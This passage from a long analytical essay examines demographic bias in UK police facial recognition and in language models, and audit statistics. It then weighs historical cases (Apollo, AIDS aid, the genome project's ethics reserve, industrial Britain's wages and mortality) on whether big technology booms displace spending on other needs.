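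The trouble came when the person wasn't in the database and the software should have returned nobody. How often it returned someone anyway depended on the threshold, the similarity score that two faces must reach to count as a match:

| Threshold | Right person found, all groups | False match, white people | False match, Black people | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 51.0% | 39.4 | 4 |
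| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 23.7% | 21.3 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 5.5% | 5.5 | over 100 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.6 | – |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | – |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 lowered the false match rate for everyone, and lowered it most for Black people in absolute terms. The gap between Black and white people shrank by more than four fifths, but the ratio between their rates rose from about 4 to over 100. The exact ratio at 0.80 means little, because the white rate is so low that its margin of error is as large as the rate itself. But the burden on Black women is clear. At that threshold, 9.9% of searches for absent Black women produced a false match, against 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women.

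A threshold of 0.90 removed the false matches but created another gap, because the software now missed 13% of the Black volunteers who were in the database, 9% of the white ones and 2% of the Asian ones. A missed match may be welcome to a suspect, but it is worse for a missing person whom the police are trying to identify.

Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024 from an earlier review by the laboratory. Wilding and Boffey report that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change a month later. Some of the lost leads were surely innocent people, but the stricter setting probably lost many correct matches too, because CCTV pictures are often worse than the laboratory's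 photographs. By November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches, though nobody knows how many people the police had questioned by mistake.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard about the bias only at the end of that month. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

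### Better technology or better scrutiny?

The test of the replacement software is the best evidence that more capable systems can discriminate less. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same photographs. Over a wide range of thresholds, the new algorithm found every volunteer who was in the database and returned no false matches, so it had no demographic gap. At a looser setting that produced false matches in 5% of searches, there was a statistically significant difference by age but not by race or sex. The old software had shown a large racial gap even at a lower overall error rate.

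The improvement has limits. At a setting strict enough to miss 5% of the people in the database, the new algorithm missed 7.5% of Black volunteers and 2.6% of Asian volunteers. The test also used mostly clear photographs, but the police will submit many unclear ones.

We can't cleanly separate how much of this progress came from technology and how much from audits. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says *Gender Shades* prompted NIST to start measuring gaps between groups. Developers who wanted to look good in NIST's results then had a reason to close those gaps, so some of what looks like general technical progress is a response to fairness work.

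The British case also shows that improvements made in the laboratory don't automatically reach the public. The police were still using a 2020 version of the software, although its maker, Cognitec, had updated it several times. The Home Office says it bought a new algorithm in response to the test results.

### How accuracy can rise while a gap widens

Overall accuracy can improve even if a system gets worse for one group. Suppose an employer has 1,000 qualified applicants, 800 men and 200 women, and uses a filter that rejects 30% of the men and 60% of the women. The filter wrongly rejects 240 men and 120 women, or 36% of the total. The employer then switches to a more capable model that rejects 10% of the men and 62% of the women. This model wrongly rejects 80 men and 124 women, or about 20% of the total.

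The vendor can advertise that wrongful rejections have fallen by more than two fifths. But the gap between men and women has grown from 30 percentage points to 52, and four more qualified women have lost an interview. If *w* is the share of qualified applicants who are men, and *m* and *f* are the error rates for men and women, then

overall error = *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *f*

When *w* is 0.8, a one-point improvement for men lowers the overall error four times as much as a one-point improvement for women. A developer who tries only to lower the overall error will therefore tend to work on the majority, for whom there is usually more training data too. The gap doesn't have to widen, because the same vendor could have narrowed it by improving accuracy for women instead. But somebody has to measure the two groups separately to know whether the gap widened or narrowed.

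That measurement is difficult. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that auditors who divide people by race, sex and age at once end up with small groups and noisy results, so they raise false alarms about some groups and overlook real gaps in others. The British test included 60 Black women and measured a false match rate of 9.9% for them, but with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. Ferrara proposes calculating beforehand the smallest gap that an audit of a given size could detect.

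More capable systems make this problem worse because they make fewer errors, and auditors need errors to compare error rates. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested a system that scans people walking past a camera and compares them with a watchlist. At a threshold that some police operations have used, only three volunteers triggered a false alert, even with a watchlist of 180,000 faces. The laboratory judged the system equitable at this threshold for normal watchlists, partly because the differences weren't statistically significant. None of the three volunteers was white, but that would happen about one time in five if false alerts occurred at random among volunteers. The system may well be fair at this threshold, but the test could hardly have detected unfairness from three false alerts.

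At a slightly lower threshold, the system produced enough false alerts to compare, and the laboratory judged it not equitable when used with a watchlist of 18,000. So as systems improve and errors become rarer, auditors need more volunteers and more money to find out whether the remaining errors fall on one group.

### Language models and hidden prejudice

In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported the same split in language models in *Nature*. Larger models showed less open prejudice against Black people than smaller ones, but no less covert prejudice. To test for covert prejudice, the researchers gave models text in African American English, a dialect spoken mainly by Black Americans, and text in standard American English. They never mentioned race, and examined what the models associated with the speakers.

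An ordinary bias test could easily miss this. HELM Safety combines five tests, including BBQ, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes. Stanford HAI reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, better than those of 2023. This is real progress, but the other four tests cover problems such as harassment and self-harm, and a model that scored 0.99 on each of them and only 0.80 on BBQ would still average 0.95. BBQ's questions about groups of people are also fairly direct, so it is better suited to finding open prejudice than the kind that Hofmann and colleagues found.

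Models can also put dialect speakers at a disadvantage without any prejudice, because they interpret their dialect less accurately. On a Slovenian test of common sense, several leading models lost close to half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect. On a set of Arabic tests, a model developed in the Arabic-speaking world outscored GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have probably narrowed such gaps, and the case for relying on more capable models is strongest here, because the failure is one of skill. But the regional developer achieved its result by building a model for Arabic rather than waiting for larger general models.

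The most capable model doesn't always produce the least toxic content. In a 2024 comparison of 11 models by Cecchini and colleagues, described by Stanford HAI, GPT-4 led on accuracy and on robustness, which means giving steady answers when a question is reworded. Llama 2 7B, a far smaller model, was the best at avoiding toxic content, with a score of 0.98. Mistral 7B, which is about the same size, scored 0.39. Size can't explain that difference, so it probably reflects how the developers trained each model. These models are now old, but developers still decide what to train for.

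None of these tests measures what would happen to a job applicant. A model could answer every question about working mothers correctly and still mark down a résumé for a career break. An auditor can check by giving it résumés that are alike except for the name or the break, which a frontier model can write cheaply. If about half of the résumés pass, the auditor needs roughly 19,000 from each group to measure a difference to within one percentage point. With 300 from each group, the margin of error is eight points.

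Auditors should look for gaps that favour a group as well as gaps that disadvantage it. Developers train models to avoid prejudice, and they can overcorrect, as they did with the pictures of historical figures that President Trump cited in his order against "woke AI". A model that has learned to avoid a stereotype about one group may favour that group or rate another lower. The direction of the gap is hard to predict from a model's general ability, and it could change with the next version.

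### When one improvement undoes another

Improving another property of a model may also make it less fair. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers on four sets of faces and tried to improve fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness one at a time. To protect privacy, they added random noise during training to hide whether a particular person's photograph was in the data. The noise made the models less fair and less explainable, and lowered accuracy by as much as 33 percentage points. Methods aimed at fairness worked only on the most unbalanced set of faces, and they made the models less explainable and less robust.

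Noise added to protect privacy tends to hurt small groups most because they have less data to offset it. Wasif and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern among hospitals when they studied a way to train a shared model without handing over patients' records. In a test on Alzheimer's scans, stronger privacy protection lowered accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals with less data.

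Some of these conflicts can be avoided with more computing power. Wasif and colleagues also tried two methods that protect privacy with encryption instead of noise, which kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power. Cheaper computing would therefore make such methods easier to use, while a shortage of chips caused by the frontier boom would make them harder to use. Kemmerzell and Schreiner also found that training on more varied images improved robustness, explainability and accuracy with only small losses in fairness and privacy. These studies concern narrow tasks, and a frontier developer might manage the conflicts better, but it would have to measure fairness after each change to know.

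### Fair software, unfair use

A system can make equally few mistakes about every group and still treat people unfairly if its owner has asked it to predict the wrong thing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to be poorer and live further from work, they will be late more often, even if they are better at the job. A more capable model would predict lateness more accurately and so exclude them more reliably.

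Biased records cause a similar problem. In the 1980s a British medical school built a program to sort its applications, using its own past decisions as examples. The program reproduced those decisions closely, including their discrimination against women and people with an immigrant background, so a more accurate program would have been no fairer.

Equal results for two groups can also be misleading. Ferrara notes that a model may favour a group on one characteristic and penalise it on another, so the effects cancel out. A hiring filter might give women extra credit for their degrees and mark them down for career breaks. Women and men could then pass at the same rate, and an audit that compared only those two groups would miss that qualified mothers were losing out to women without children.

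The fairness of police facial recognition depends heavily on whose faces the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would appear as the closest wrong match in two cases, one where the searches reflected the population of England and Wales and one where they reflected arrests. With the same software and no similarity threshold, Black men made up 5% of these wrong matches in the first case and 10% in the second. The laboratory concluded that the choice of searches can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

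The number of people wrongly flagged also depends on how much the police use the technology. The live system raised a false alert for about one in 5,700 passers-by with a watchlist of 18,000 faces, but for only one in 57,000 with a watchlist a tenth as long. In a crowd of 100,000, that is roughly 18 people wrongly flagged instead of two. If a new version halved the error rate and the police made the watchlist four times as long, they would stop twice as many innocent people as before, assuming they stopped everyone it flagged. Such an increase in use is plausible, since the Home Office commissioned its tests of the national database alongside plans to increase searching significantly.

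Police forces can also decide to wait, as Essex Police did when it paused live facial recognition after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Elsewhere the safeguards have been weaker than the Home Office suggested when it said that trained officers check every match. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators didn't know that a match is a lead rather than evidence. Some officers had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, and a few had relied too heavily on the results. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Better software would give investigators fewer false matches, but it wouldn't ensure that they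 checked the matches they received.

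## Did Apollo, AIDS funding and the genome project take money from other needs?

Earlier booms are better evidence than the AI boom in one respect, because their budgets are complete and we know what happened next. But people remember Apollo because it was spectacular and had prominent critics, and a boom that quietly took money from an obscure programme would not be among the cases studied. The most important comparison is also missing in each case. For Apollo, it would be with an otherwise identical United States that never went to the Moon. Apollo, AIDS aid and the genome project also spent mainly public money. Congress voted on both rockets and welfare, whereas few AI investors would otherwise have paid for fairness work, so displacement should be easier to find in these cases than in private investment.

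### Apollo's critics

On 15 July 1969, the day before Apollo 11 left for the Moon, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy arrived at the Kennedy Space Center with two mule-drawn wagons. Twenty-five poor African American families came with him (*Grounding the Space Race*, 2018). Abernathy told Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, that he was proud of Apollo, but that a fifth of Americans couldn't afford basic needs such as food and housing. According to Bartels's *Hundreds Demonstrated Against Poverty at Apollo 11 Moon Launch*, he asked Paine to let some protesters watch the launch and to have NASA help fight poverty. Paine agreed, and wrote afterwards that if cancelling the launch could solve poverty, NASA would cancel it.

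Like Abernathy, many others objected to the government's priorities, including Roy Wilkins, who led the NAACP, the largest civil rights organisation. The Nation reported that protesters had picketed NASA's centre in Houston during the previous mission, demanding that the government spend on housing instead of Moon bases. William Ryan, a congressman from New York, thought the space programme was hurting the poor.

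President Kennedy had raised a similar worry in private seven years earlier. In November 1962 he met James Webb, Paine's predecessor, to discuss whether an extra $440 million would bring the Moon landing forward by six months. The *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* records Kennedy asking why the country should spend five or six billion dollars a year on space “when all these other programs are starving to death”.

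Kennedy wanted NASA to make the Moon its top priority and let other space research wait, because he thought only beating the Soviet Union could justify spending so much. He wasn't proposing to spend less, and he gave little evidence that Apollo had taken money from anything in particular. The closest he came to an example was research on turning seawater into fresh water, which received $7 million.

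The meeting provides better evidence that Apollo displaced other work inside NASA. David Bell, the president's budget director, recalled that the agency had already moved money into the lunar landing from other parts of the budget. Webb's deputy, Hugh Dryden, feared that taking a $500 million Apollo overrun from NASA's other projects would ruin them. Weather satellites and space science competed most closely with Apollo because the same administrator could move money between them. Microsoft's executives could likewise move money between their ethics team and other projects.

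### Social spending during the space race

In the table below, social spending comes from govinfo's *Historical Tables*, NASA's spending from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*, and the official poverty rate from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Poverty Status of People by Family Relationship*. The third column covers everything the budget calls "human resources", including pensions. The fourth excludes Social Security and veterans' benefits, so it is closer to the programs Apollo's critics wanted to expand, though it still includes federal employees' pensions.

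| Year | NASA, $bn | All social spending, $bn | Without Social Security and veterans, $bn | Poverty rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | – | 26.2 | 9.1 | 22.2% |
| 1961 | – | 29.8 | 11.7 | 21.9% |
| 1962 | 1.3 | 31.6 | 11.6 | 21.0% |
| 1963 | 2.6 | 33.5 | 12.2 | 19.5% |
| 1964 | 4.2 | 35.3 | 13.0 | 19.0% |
| 1965 | 5.1 | 36.6 | 13.4 | 17.3% |
| 1966 | 5.9 | 43.3 | 16.6 | 14.7% |
| 1967 | 5.4 | 51.3 | 22.8 | 14.2% |
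| 1968 | 4.7 | 59.4 | 28.5 | 12.8% |
| 1969 | 4.3 | 66.4 | 31.5 | 12.1% |
| 1970 | 3.8 | 75.3 | 36.4 | 12.6% |
| 1971 | 3.4 | 91.9 | 46.3 | 12.5% |
| 1972 | 3.4 | 107.2 | 56.3 | 11.9% |
| 1973 | 3.3 | 119.5 | 58.4 | 11.1% |

The NASA series starts in 1962, but all federal spending on science and space came to only $0.6 billion in 1960. The amounts are not adjusted for inflation. Prices rose by about half between 1960 and 1973, so the sixfold increase in the fourth column was about fourfold after inflation.

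Spending in Apollo's early years gives Kennedy's complaint some support. Between 1962 and 1965 NASA's spending rose by $3.8 billion, while the narrower group of social programmes gained $1.8 billion. All social spending fell from 5.6% to 5.3% of the economy. But the whole federal budget was also shrinking relative to the economy, and social programmes' share of that budget rose from 29.6% to 30.9%. If Apollo held social spending back, it slowed the growth of that spending rather than reversing it.

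Social spending then rose sharply while NASA's budget was at its peak. On 30 July 1965, in the first month of the budget year in which NASA spent the most, President Johnson signed the law creating Medicare, which insures older people, and Medicaid, which insures many poor people. Medicare cost almost nothing that budget year because its benefits hadn't started, but by 1968 it cost $4.6 billion, nearly as much as NASA. Congress was evidently willing to create a second programme of similar size while it was paying for Apollo.

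The Vietnam War was a much larger competitor for federal money than Apollo. Defence spending rose by $31 billion between 1965 and 1968, more than five times NASA's budget in its peak year. NASA's spending fell by $1.2 billion between 1966 and 1968, and nobody can trace where that money went. It may have paid for part of Medicare or part of the war.

The sums were still large enough to matter to poor people. About 28.5 million Americans were officially poor in 1966, so NASA's $5.9 billion would have come to about $208 for each of them. A family of four would have received about $830, a quarter of its poverty line of about $3,300 a year. Abernathy was right that the money could have done a great deal of good, but to show counterfactual displacement, he would also have had to show that Congress would otherwise have spent it on the poor.

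NASA's spending had already fallen by 28% from its peak when Abernathy met Paine, and it kept falling after the landing. As Apollo wound down, politicians treated space and poverty as competitors for money. The Senate majority leader, Mike Mansfield, said he would oppose new space adventures “until problems here on earth are solved”, according to openDemocracy. Ed Koch, a congressman from New York, wouldn't vote for money to look for microbes on Mars when there were rats in Harlem apartments. The critics' argument may have helped to cut NASA's budget. But those cuts could have paid for only about 3% of the $76 billion growth in all social spending between 1966 and 1973, which suggests that social programmes grew mainly because Congress wanted them to.

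### What happened to poverty

Poverty fell by almost half during the boom, and fell fastest while NASA was growing. The new social programmes should not be credited with most of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in 2024* explains that the official rate counts cash income before taxes, and that most of this income comes from current or past work. The rate therefore excludes the medical care that Medicare and Medicaid paid for. The Center on Poverty and Social Policy's *2023 Poverty Rates in Historical Perspective* finds, using broader measures, that government transfers reduced poverty much less in 1967 than in 2023.

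Jobs and rising pay probably caused most of the fall in poverty in the 1960s, as the growth view predicts. That view explains the years after 1973 less well. Economic output per person has more than doubled since then, but the official poverty rate only fell from 11.1% in 1973 to 10.6% in 2024. Hardship fell by more than the official rate shows, because the rate doesn't count food aid or tax credits. But governments chose to provide these benefits, so their effect supports the political explanation at least as well as the growth one.

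The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the total at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or $28 billion with the related Gemini and robotic missions. That is less than the narrower group of social programmes cost in 1968 alone. The government could stop paying for Apollo once it was finished, but a family that receives help with food this year will probably need it next year too.

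### Why the Moon was easier

Paine told Abernathy that NASA's achievements were “child's play” compared with the human problems that concerned the protesters. This belief was convenient for the head of NASA, but the economist Richard Nelson made a serious argument of the same kind in his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*. People often asked why a country that could land men on the Moon couldn't fix its poorest neighbourhoods. Nelson thought the question wrongly assumed that the two tasks differed only in how much money and organisation each received.

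Part of the difference is political. Everybody could tell whether astronauts had reached the Moon and come back alive, and few people lost anything if they did. People disagree about what counts as improving a city's schools or housing, and any answer will leave some landlords, taxpayers or teachers worse off, so better engineering can't settle the disagreement.

The other difference is know-how. A rocket engineer can test an engine, find the part that failed and build a better engine, which will work much the same way in Florida as in Alabama. A teaching method that succeeds in one classroom may fail in the next, because so much depends on the teacher and the children. Nelson (2011), in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, contrasted the great advances in preventing and curing disease with the small progress in how we educate children.

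If Nelson is right, moving Apollo's billions to the cities would have achieved less than critics hoped. But his argument applies to some social problems much better than others. A retired person who can't afford hospital care needs money, and Medicare supplied it without requiring a scientific discovery. A problem can also be difficult and still have received too few resources, because a field with little know-how may need more researchers and experiments, which cost money.

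Fairness work involves both kinds of problem. Finding bias in a hiring filter is like testing an engine, because an auditor can run the filter, change it and run it again. Deciding which applicants are "qualified", or persuading thousands of employers to replace a filter that suits them, is more like reforming schools. A frontier laboratory's engineers could contribute a lot to the first kind of work if they had the time, but they have no special advantage in the second.

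### Did AIDS money displace other health aid?

Aid for HIV offers a better statistical test than Apollo because donors funded several diseases in dozens of countries. If HIV money displaced other health aid, countries that received much more HIV money should have lost aid for other health problems. Diseases also compete for funding more directly than rockets and welfare do, since the same officials often decide how much each receives.

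In 2008 the political scientist Jeremy Shiffman examined whether donors' funding for HIV had displaced other health aid between 1992 and 2005. He compared HIV aid with aid for population programmes (such as family planning), other infectious diseases and general health systems. HIV's share grew quickly while population aid stagnated, which is consistent with displacement. But total health aid quadrupled, which left room for other causes to grow as well. Shiffman concluded that displacement was probably happening, but that the growth in total aid had lessened it.

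A later study by Shiffman and two colleagues found that HIV's share of health aid rose from 5.5% in 1998 to almost half in 2007. But other causes may not have lost money. If total aid had tripled over those years, aid for everything else would have grown by about two thirds.

Trends like these also can't separate HIV from everything else that changed. Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011), in *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, tried to do this with a regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other influences constant. Their 2010 working paper describes the method. They used records of the aid that 44 countries received between 1991 and 2007, and chose countries that had malaria, tuberculosis and many deaths from HIV as well as weak health systems. For malaria, their model amounts to this, with all aid measured in logarithms:

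malaria aid = *a* × HIV aid to the same country + *b* × HIV aid to other countries + *c* × last year's malaria aid + everything else

A negative *a* would mean that a country lost malaria aid when it got more for HIV, and a negative *b* that donors took the money from malaria programmes in other countries. The model also included HIV aid from the year before, in case donors had already committed their malaria money and couldn't cut it at once. "Everything else" covered national income, lasting differences between countries and changes that affected every country in the same year. Lordan and colleagues ran the model separately for malaria, tuberculosis, general health systems and all other health aid.

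They looked for lost dollars rather than lost share, because a rise in one share always lowers another. They tested whether a country got less malaria aid than we'd expect from its own history and from what other countries received that year, which is closer to measuring counterfactual displacement than absolute displacement.

The clearest result is that a 1% rise in HIV aid to a country went with a fall of about 0.09% in its aid for general health systems. At that rate, if HIV aid doubled, health-system aid would fall by about 6%. A country that had been receiving $50 million for HIV and $20 million for its health system would gain $50 million in HIV aid and lose about $1.2 million in health-system aid. The displacement is real but small compared with the new money.

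Lordan and colleagues reported that a 1% rise in HIV aid led to an 11% fall in malaria aid the following year, an effect they called large and worrying. The estimate is too large to believe, because it implies that a country whose HIV aid rose by 10% would lose almost two thirds of its malaria aid, and one whose HIV aid doubled would lose practically all of it. Many countries' HIV aid more than doubled in these years without wiping out their malaria programmes. The researchers also found no significant effect on malaria aid in the same year. Their model most likely did not fully separate the effect of HIV aid from other changes over time, so the result is at best weak evidence that malaria lost some aid.

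They found no displacement of aid for tuberculosis, and had a good explanation: people with HIV are much more likely to develop active tuberculosis, so a donor who cares about one disease has a reason to fund work on the other. Research on extinction risk from AI and audits of AI hiring filters overlap much less, so a donor has less reason to fund both.

The study found no sign that donors took money from other countries to pay for HIV, and no significant displacement of any kind in countries where at most 1% of adults had the virus. However, the first finding doesn't rule out the worldwide shift that health advocates were worried about. If donors had responded to AIDS by cutting malaria aid equally in all 44 countries, the model would have counted the cut as a general change in that year, not as displacement.

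The evidence on American aid is similarly mixed. *‘Show me the money’*, which examines US health funding from 1995 to 2019, finds that the HIV money may well have been additional, because total health aid rose with it. But the shares going to health systems and reproductive health fell. The article also reports that donors spent $47 million on HIV in Rwanda and $18 million on malaria, although malaria was the country's leading cause of illness and death. A Rwandan government report called this “a gross misallocation of resources”.

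However, misallocation is different from displacement. Rwanda might have received $18 million for malaria even without the HIV money. In that case, the HIV programmes took nothing from malaria patients, even if spending another $10 million on malaria would have saved more lives than spending it on HIV clinics.

Budget figures may also fail to show the most serious displacement. In *How countries cope with competing demands and expectations*, a provincial official in the Democratic Republic of the Congo said HIV was taking over other health priorities, and a donor's representative in Ghana thought the amount of HIV money was “disastrous”. According to *The history of AIDS exceptionalism*, the strongest argument against treating AIDS as a special case was that the response to it undermined poor countries' health systems. A well-funded HIV programme might, for instance, hire nurses away from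 an ordinary clinic. The clinic's patients would wait longer, but its grant would stay the same, so a study of aid payments would find no displacement. Fairness work could similarly lose an experienced auditor to a frontier laboratory without any change in its funding.

### The genome project's reserved share

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, tried to prevent the neglect of ethics by funding work on it from the project's own budget. James Watson, who led the American government's part of the project, announced this plan in 1988. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) first set aside about 3% for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), and a 1993 law required at least 5%. The Department of Energy, which also funded the project, reserved about 3%.

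A reserve of this kind rules out relative displacement between the two budgets, because research on the science's effects gets more money whenever the science does. It very probably prevented counterfactual displacement too. The project was expected to cost about $3 billion, so even 3% of that was $90 million, and it's hard to imagine that scholars of genetics and law would have received anything like that without the project.

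The programme's best-known achievement is its contribution to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars health insurers and most employers from using genetic information against people. The concern was that companies might refuse to hire or insure people whose genes put them at risk of a disease, and that people who feared this might avoid useful tests. In 1995, an ELSI working group helped draw up recommendations against genetic discrimination by health insurers, and Louise Slaughter first introduced a bill on the subject in Congress.

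It is uncertain how much credit ELSI deserves for the law. Patients' groups campaigned for it for years, and leading geneticists wanted it because fear of discrimination kept people from volunteering for research. The law also has large gaps, since it doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Still, Congress acted unusually early, before genetic discrimination had become common. ELSI researchers had described the harm in time for legislators to prevent much of it.

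Critics complained that the programme produced many papers but had little power. A House committee argued in 1992 that the programme had no proper way of turning its research into policy, and called for an independent body to do so. Others objected that genome agencies chose which of their own critics to fund. A scholar who depends on such grants may study how to use a genetic test responsibly but avoid asking whether anyone should sell it. Gebru makes a similar objection to fairness research funded by AI companies.

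### Whose genes researchers studied

Reserving money for ethics also did little to change who took part in the science. After the project ended, researchers began to compare the DNA of thousands of people at a time to find variants linked to particular diseases. In *Genomics is failing on diversity*, a 2016 article in *Nature*, Alice Popejoy and Stephanie Fullerton reported that 96% of the participants in such studies in 2009 had European ancestry. By 2016 the share had fallen to 81%, mostly because researchers had studied more people in Asia. In *A roadmap to increase diversity in genomic studies*, Segun Fatumo and colleagues found that it had risen to 86% in 2021, and that people of African ancestry made up only about 1%.

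These percentages count a person again each time a new study uses the same data, so a few large collections of mostly European DNA, such as Britain's UK Biobank, strongly influence them. They also do not show how fast participation grew. The total rose from about 1.7 million participants in 2009 to about 35 million in 2016, and the number without European ancestry rose from roughly 70,000 to 6.6 million. Most of the growth left out people without European ancestry, but it did not take away research they already had.

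The gap harms patients because genetic findings don't transfer well between populations. In 2019 Alicia Martin and colleagues reported in *Nature Genetics* that scores for predicting traits from DNA were about 4.5 times less accurate for people of African ancestry than for those of European ancestry. As researchers collected more European data, the scores improved for Europeans first. A hospital that adopted them could improve its average care but widen the differences between its patients. A more capable hiring filter can likewise widen the differences between applicants.

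Underrepresentation in genetic research would sometimes have been cheap to fix. Arjun Manrai and colleagues (2016) reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that laboratories had told several patients of African ancestry that they carried variants causing a dangerous heart condition. The variants were harmless and fairly common among Black Americans, but the studies linking them to the disease had included too few Black people to show this. The researchers calculated that including even a small number of Black Americans in the comparison groups would probably have prevented the mistakes.

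It would be unfair to blame ELSI for this, because its job was to study the consequences of genetics and it had no authority over which volunteers other scientists recruited. Many of the later studies took place in Britain, Iceland and other countries where an American budget rule didn't apply. Similarly, if an AI company reserved 5% of its research budget for fairness, its fairness researchers could publish excellent work on bias while the people spending the other 95% still chose the training data.

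## Industrial Britain: how long harms worsened before they were addressed

British industrialisation lasted long enough to show what happens to harms that persist for generations, whereas Apollo and the genome project ended within about fifteen years. Between about 1780 and 1875, spinning machines, power looms and steam engines helped turn Britain from a country of farms and workshops into one of factory towns. Wages lagged behind output for decades, death rates were high in large towns, and eight-year-olds worked in cotton mills. All three harms eventually eased, but historians still disagree about how much of the improvement was due to economic growth and how much to politics.

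### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels accused English industrialists of growing rich on their workers' misery. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, largely agreed. He reported that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while wages adjusted for prices rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years these wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%, but by 1900 they had still grown less than output per worker since 1780.

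Allen took other historians' estimates of national output for a few years between 1760 and 1860, filled in the missing years, and calculated output per worker. For pay, he started with the earnings of manual workers in Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated*, divided them by the cost of living, and added 14% to allow for better-paid salaried and self-employed people. He then subtracted total pay and land rents from output and counted the remainder as profit. On these figures, profits rose from about 20% of national income to over 40% by the middle of the nineteenth century, and labour's share fell from about 60% to about half. Because profit is a remainder, any underestimate of pay makes profits look too high.

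His explanation is a shortage of capital. New technology raised output only if somebody also paid for mills, houses and roads, and workers were a poor substitute for any of these. Technical progress therefore made capital more profitable. Workers on average saved nothing, so the money for new building had to come from property owners. In Allen's model, roughly,

investment = 14% of land rents + 20% of profits

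If national income is 100, with 20 going to rents and 20 to profits, investment is about 7. If profits rise to 40 and rents fall to 12, investment is almost 10. By mid-century this extra investment had caught up with the technology, and wages began to rise with output. When Allen ran the model without population growth, the pause in wage growth disappeared, because owners no longer had to house and equip so many new workers.

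The model reproduces the pause and the recovery without unions, votes or labour laws, so it is good evidence for the growth view. But in the model, only property owners can supply the savings. A government that taxed profits to build houses and drains might have ended the shortage sooner.

### How large was the pause?

In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) repeated Allen's calculation of output per worker and got 39% instead of 46%. He also noted that the 12% rise in wages depends on Feinstein's price index, and that Allen's own index gives 18%.

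Other historians have found much larger gains. Gregory Clark used different prices. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages*, used payments to people hired by the year, because nobody knows how many days a year day-labourers worked. That is a better measure of income, but a labourer who works 300 days instead of 250 earns 20% more without any rise in the daily wage. The choice of estimate largely decides whether there was a pause at all:

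| Source of wage estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 | Pay in 1840, compared with pay that had risen 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% | 19% lower |
| Allen | 18% | 15% lower |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | 3% lower |
| Clark | 46.5% | 5% higher |

Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the higher estimates, and Allen notes that even Clark's figures show that wages stopped rising for part of the period. After also allowing for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns, Feinstein found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

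Even so, employers may not have kept the difference. By 1850 a worker's pay bought about 49% more than in 1770, but it had risen by 65% relative to the price of everything Britain produced, because exports such as cotton cloth had become much cheaper. Labour's share of national income depends on the second figure. Crafts estimates that this share was 61% in 1770 and 60% in 1860. The share going to profits grew at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% to 9%. Crafts attributes slow wage growth mainly to slow productivity growth while the population was growing fast. If he is right, workers' weak bargaining power explains less of the slow growth in average wages than Acemoglu and Johnson suggest.

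It may still explain what happened to particular trades. Handloom weavers prospered while machines made cheap yarn for them, and then power looms replaced them. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, then fell back to 75 by 1830. About 240,000 people did this work in 1820 and 43,000 in 1850. Many of these weavers never benefited from the recovery in wages.

### Deaths in the towns

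Szreter and Mooney (1998), in *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate*, estimated that life expectancy at birth in Britain's largest towns was 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. Around 1841, the worst point, they put it at 25.7 years in Liverpool and 25.3 in Manchester. These figures are so low mostly because many children died young.

Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, doubts that there was a sudden crisis. The Liverpool figure covers a single year, and the Manchester figure leaves out healthier districts that later figures include. She recalculated life expectancy from seven years of deaths and kept to the same registration districts:

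| | 1838–44 | 1851–60 | 1861–70 | 1871–80 | 1881–90 | 1891–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool | 27 | 27 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Manchester | 28 | 30 | 29 | 32 | 35 | 36 |
| Average of seven large towns | 33 | 33 | 33 | 35 | 37 | 39 |

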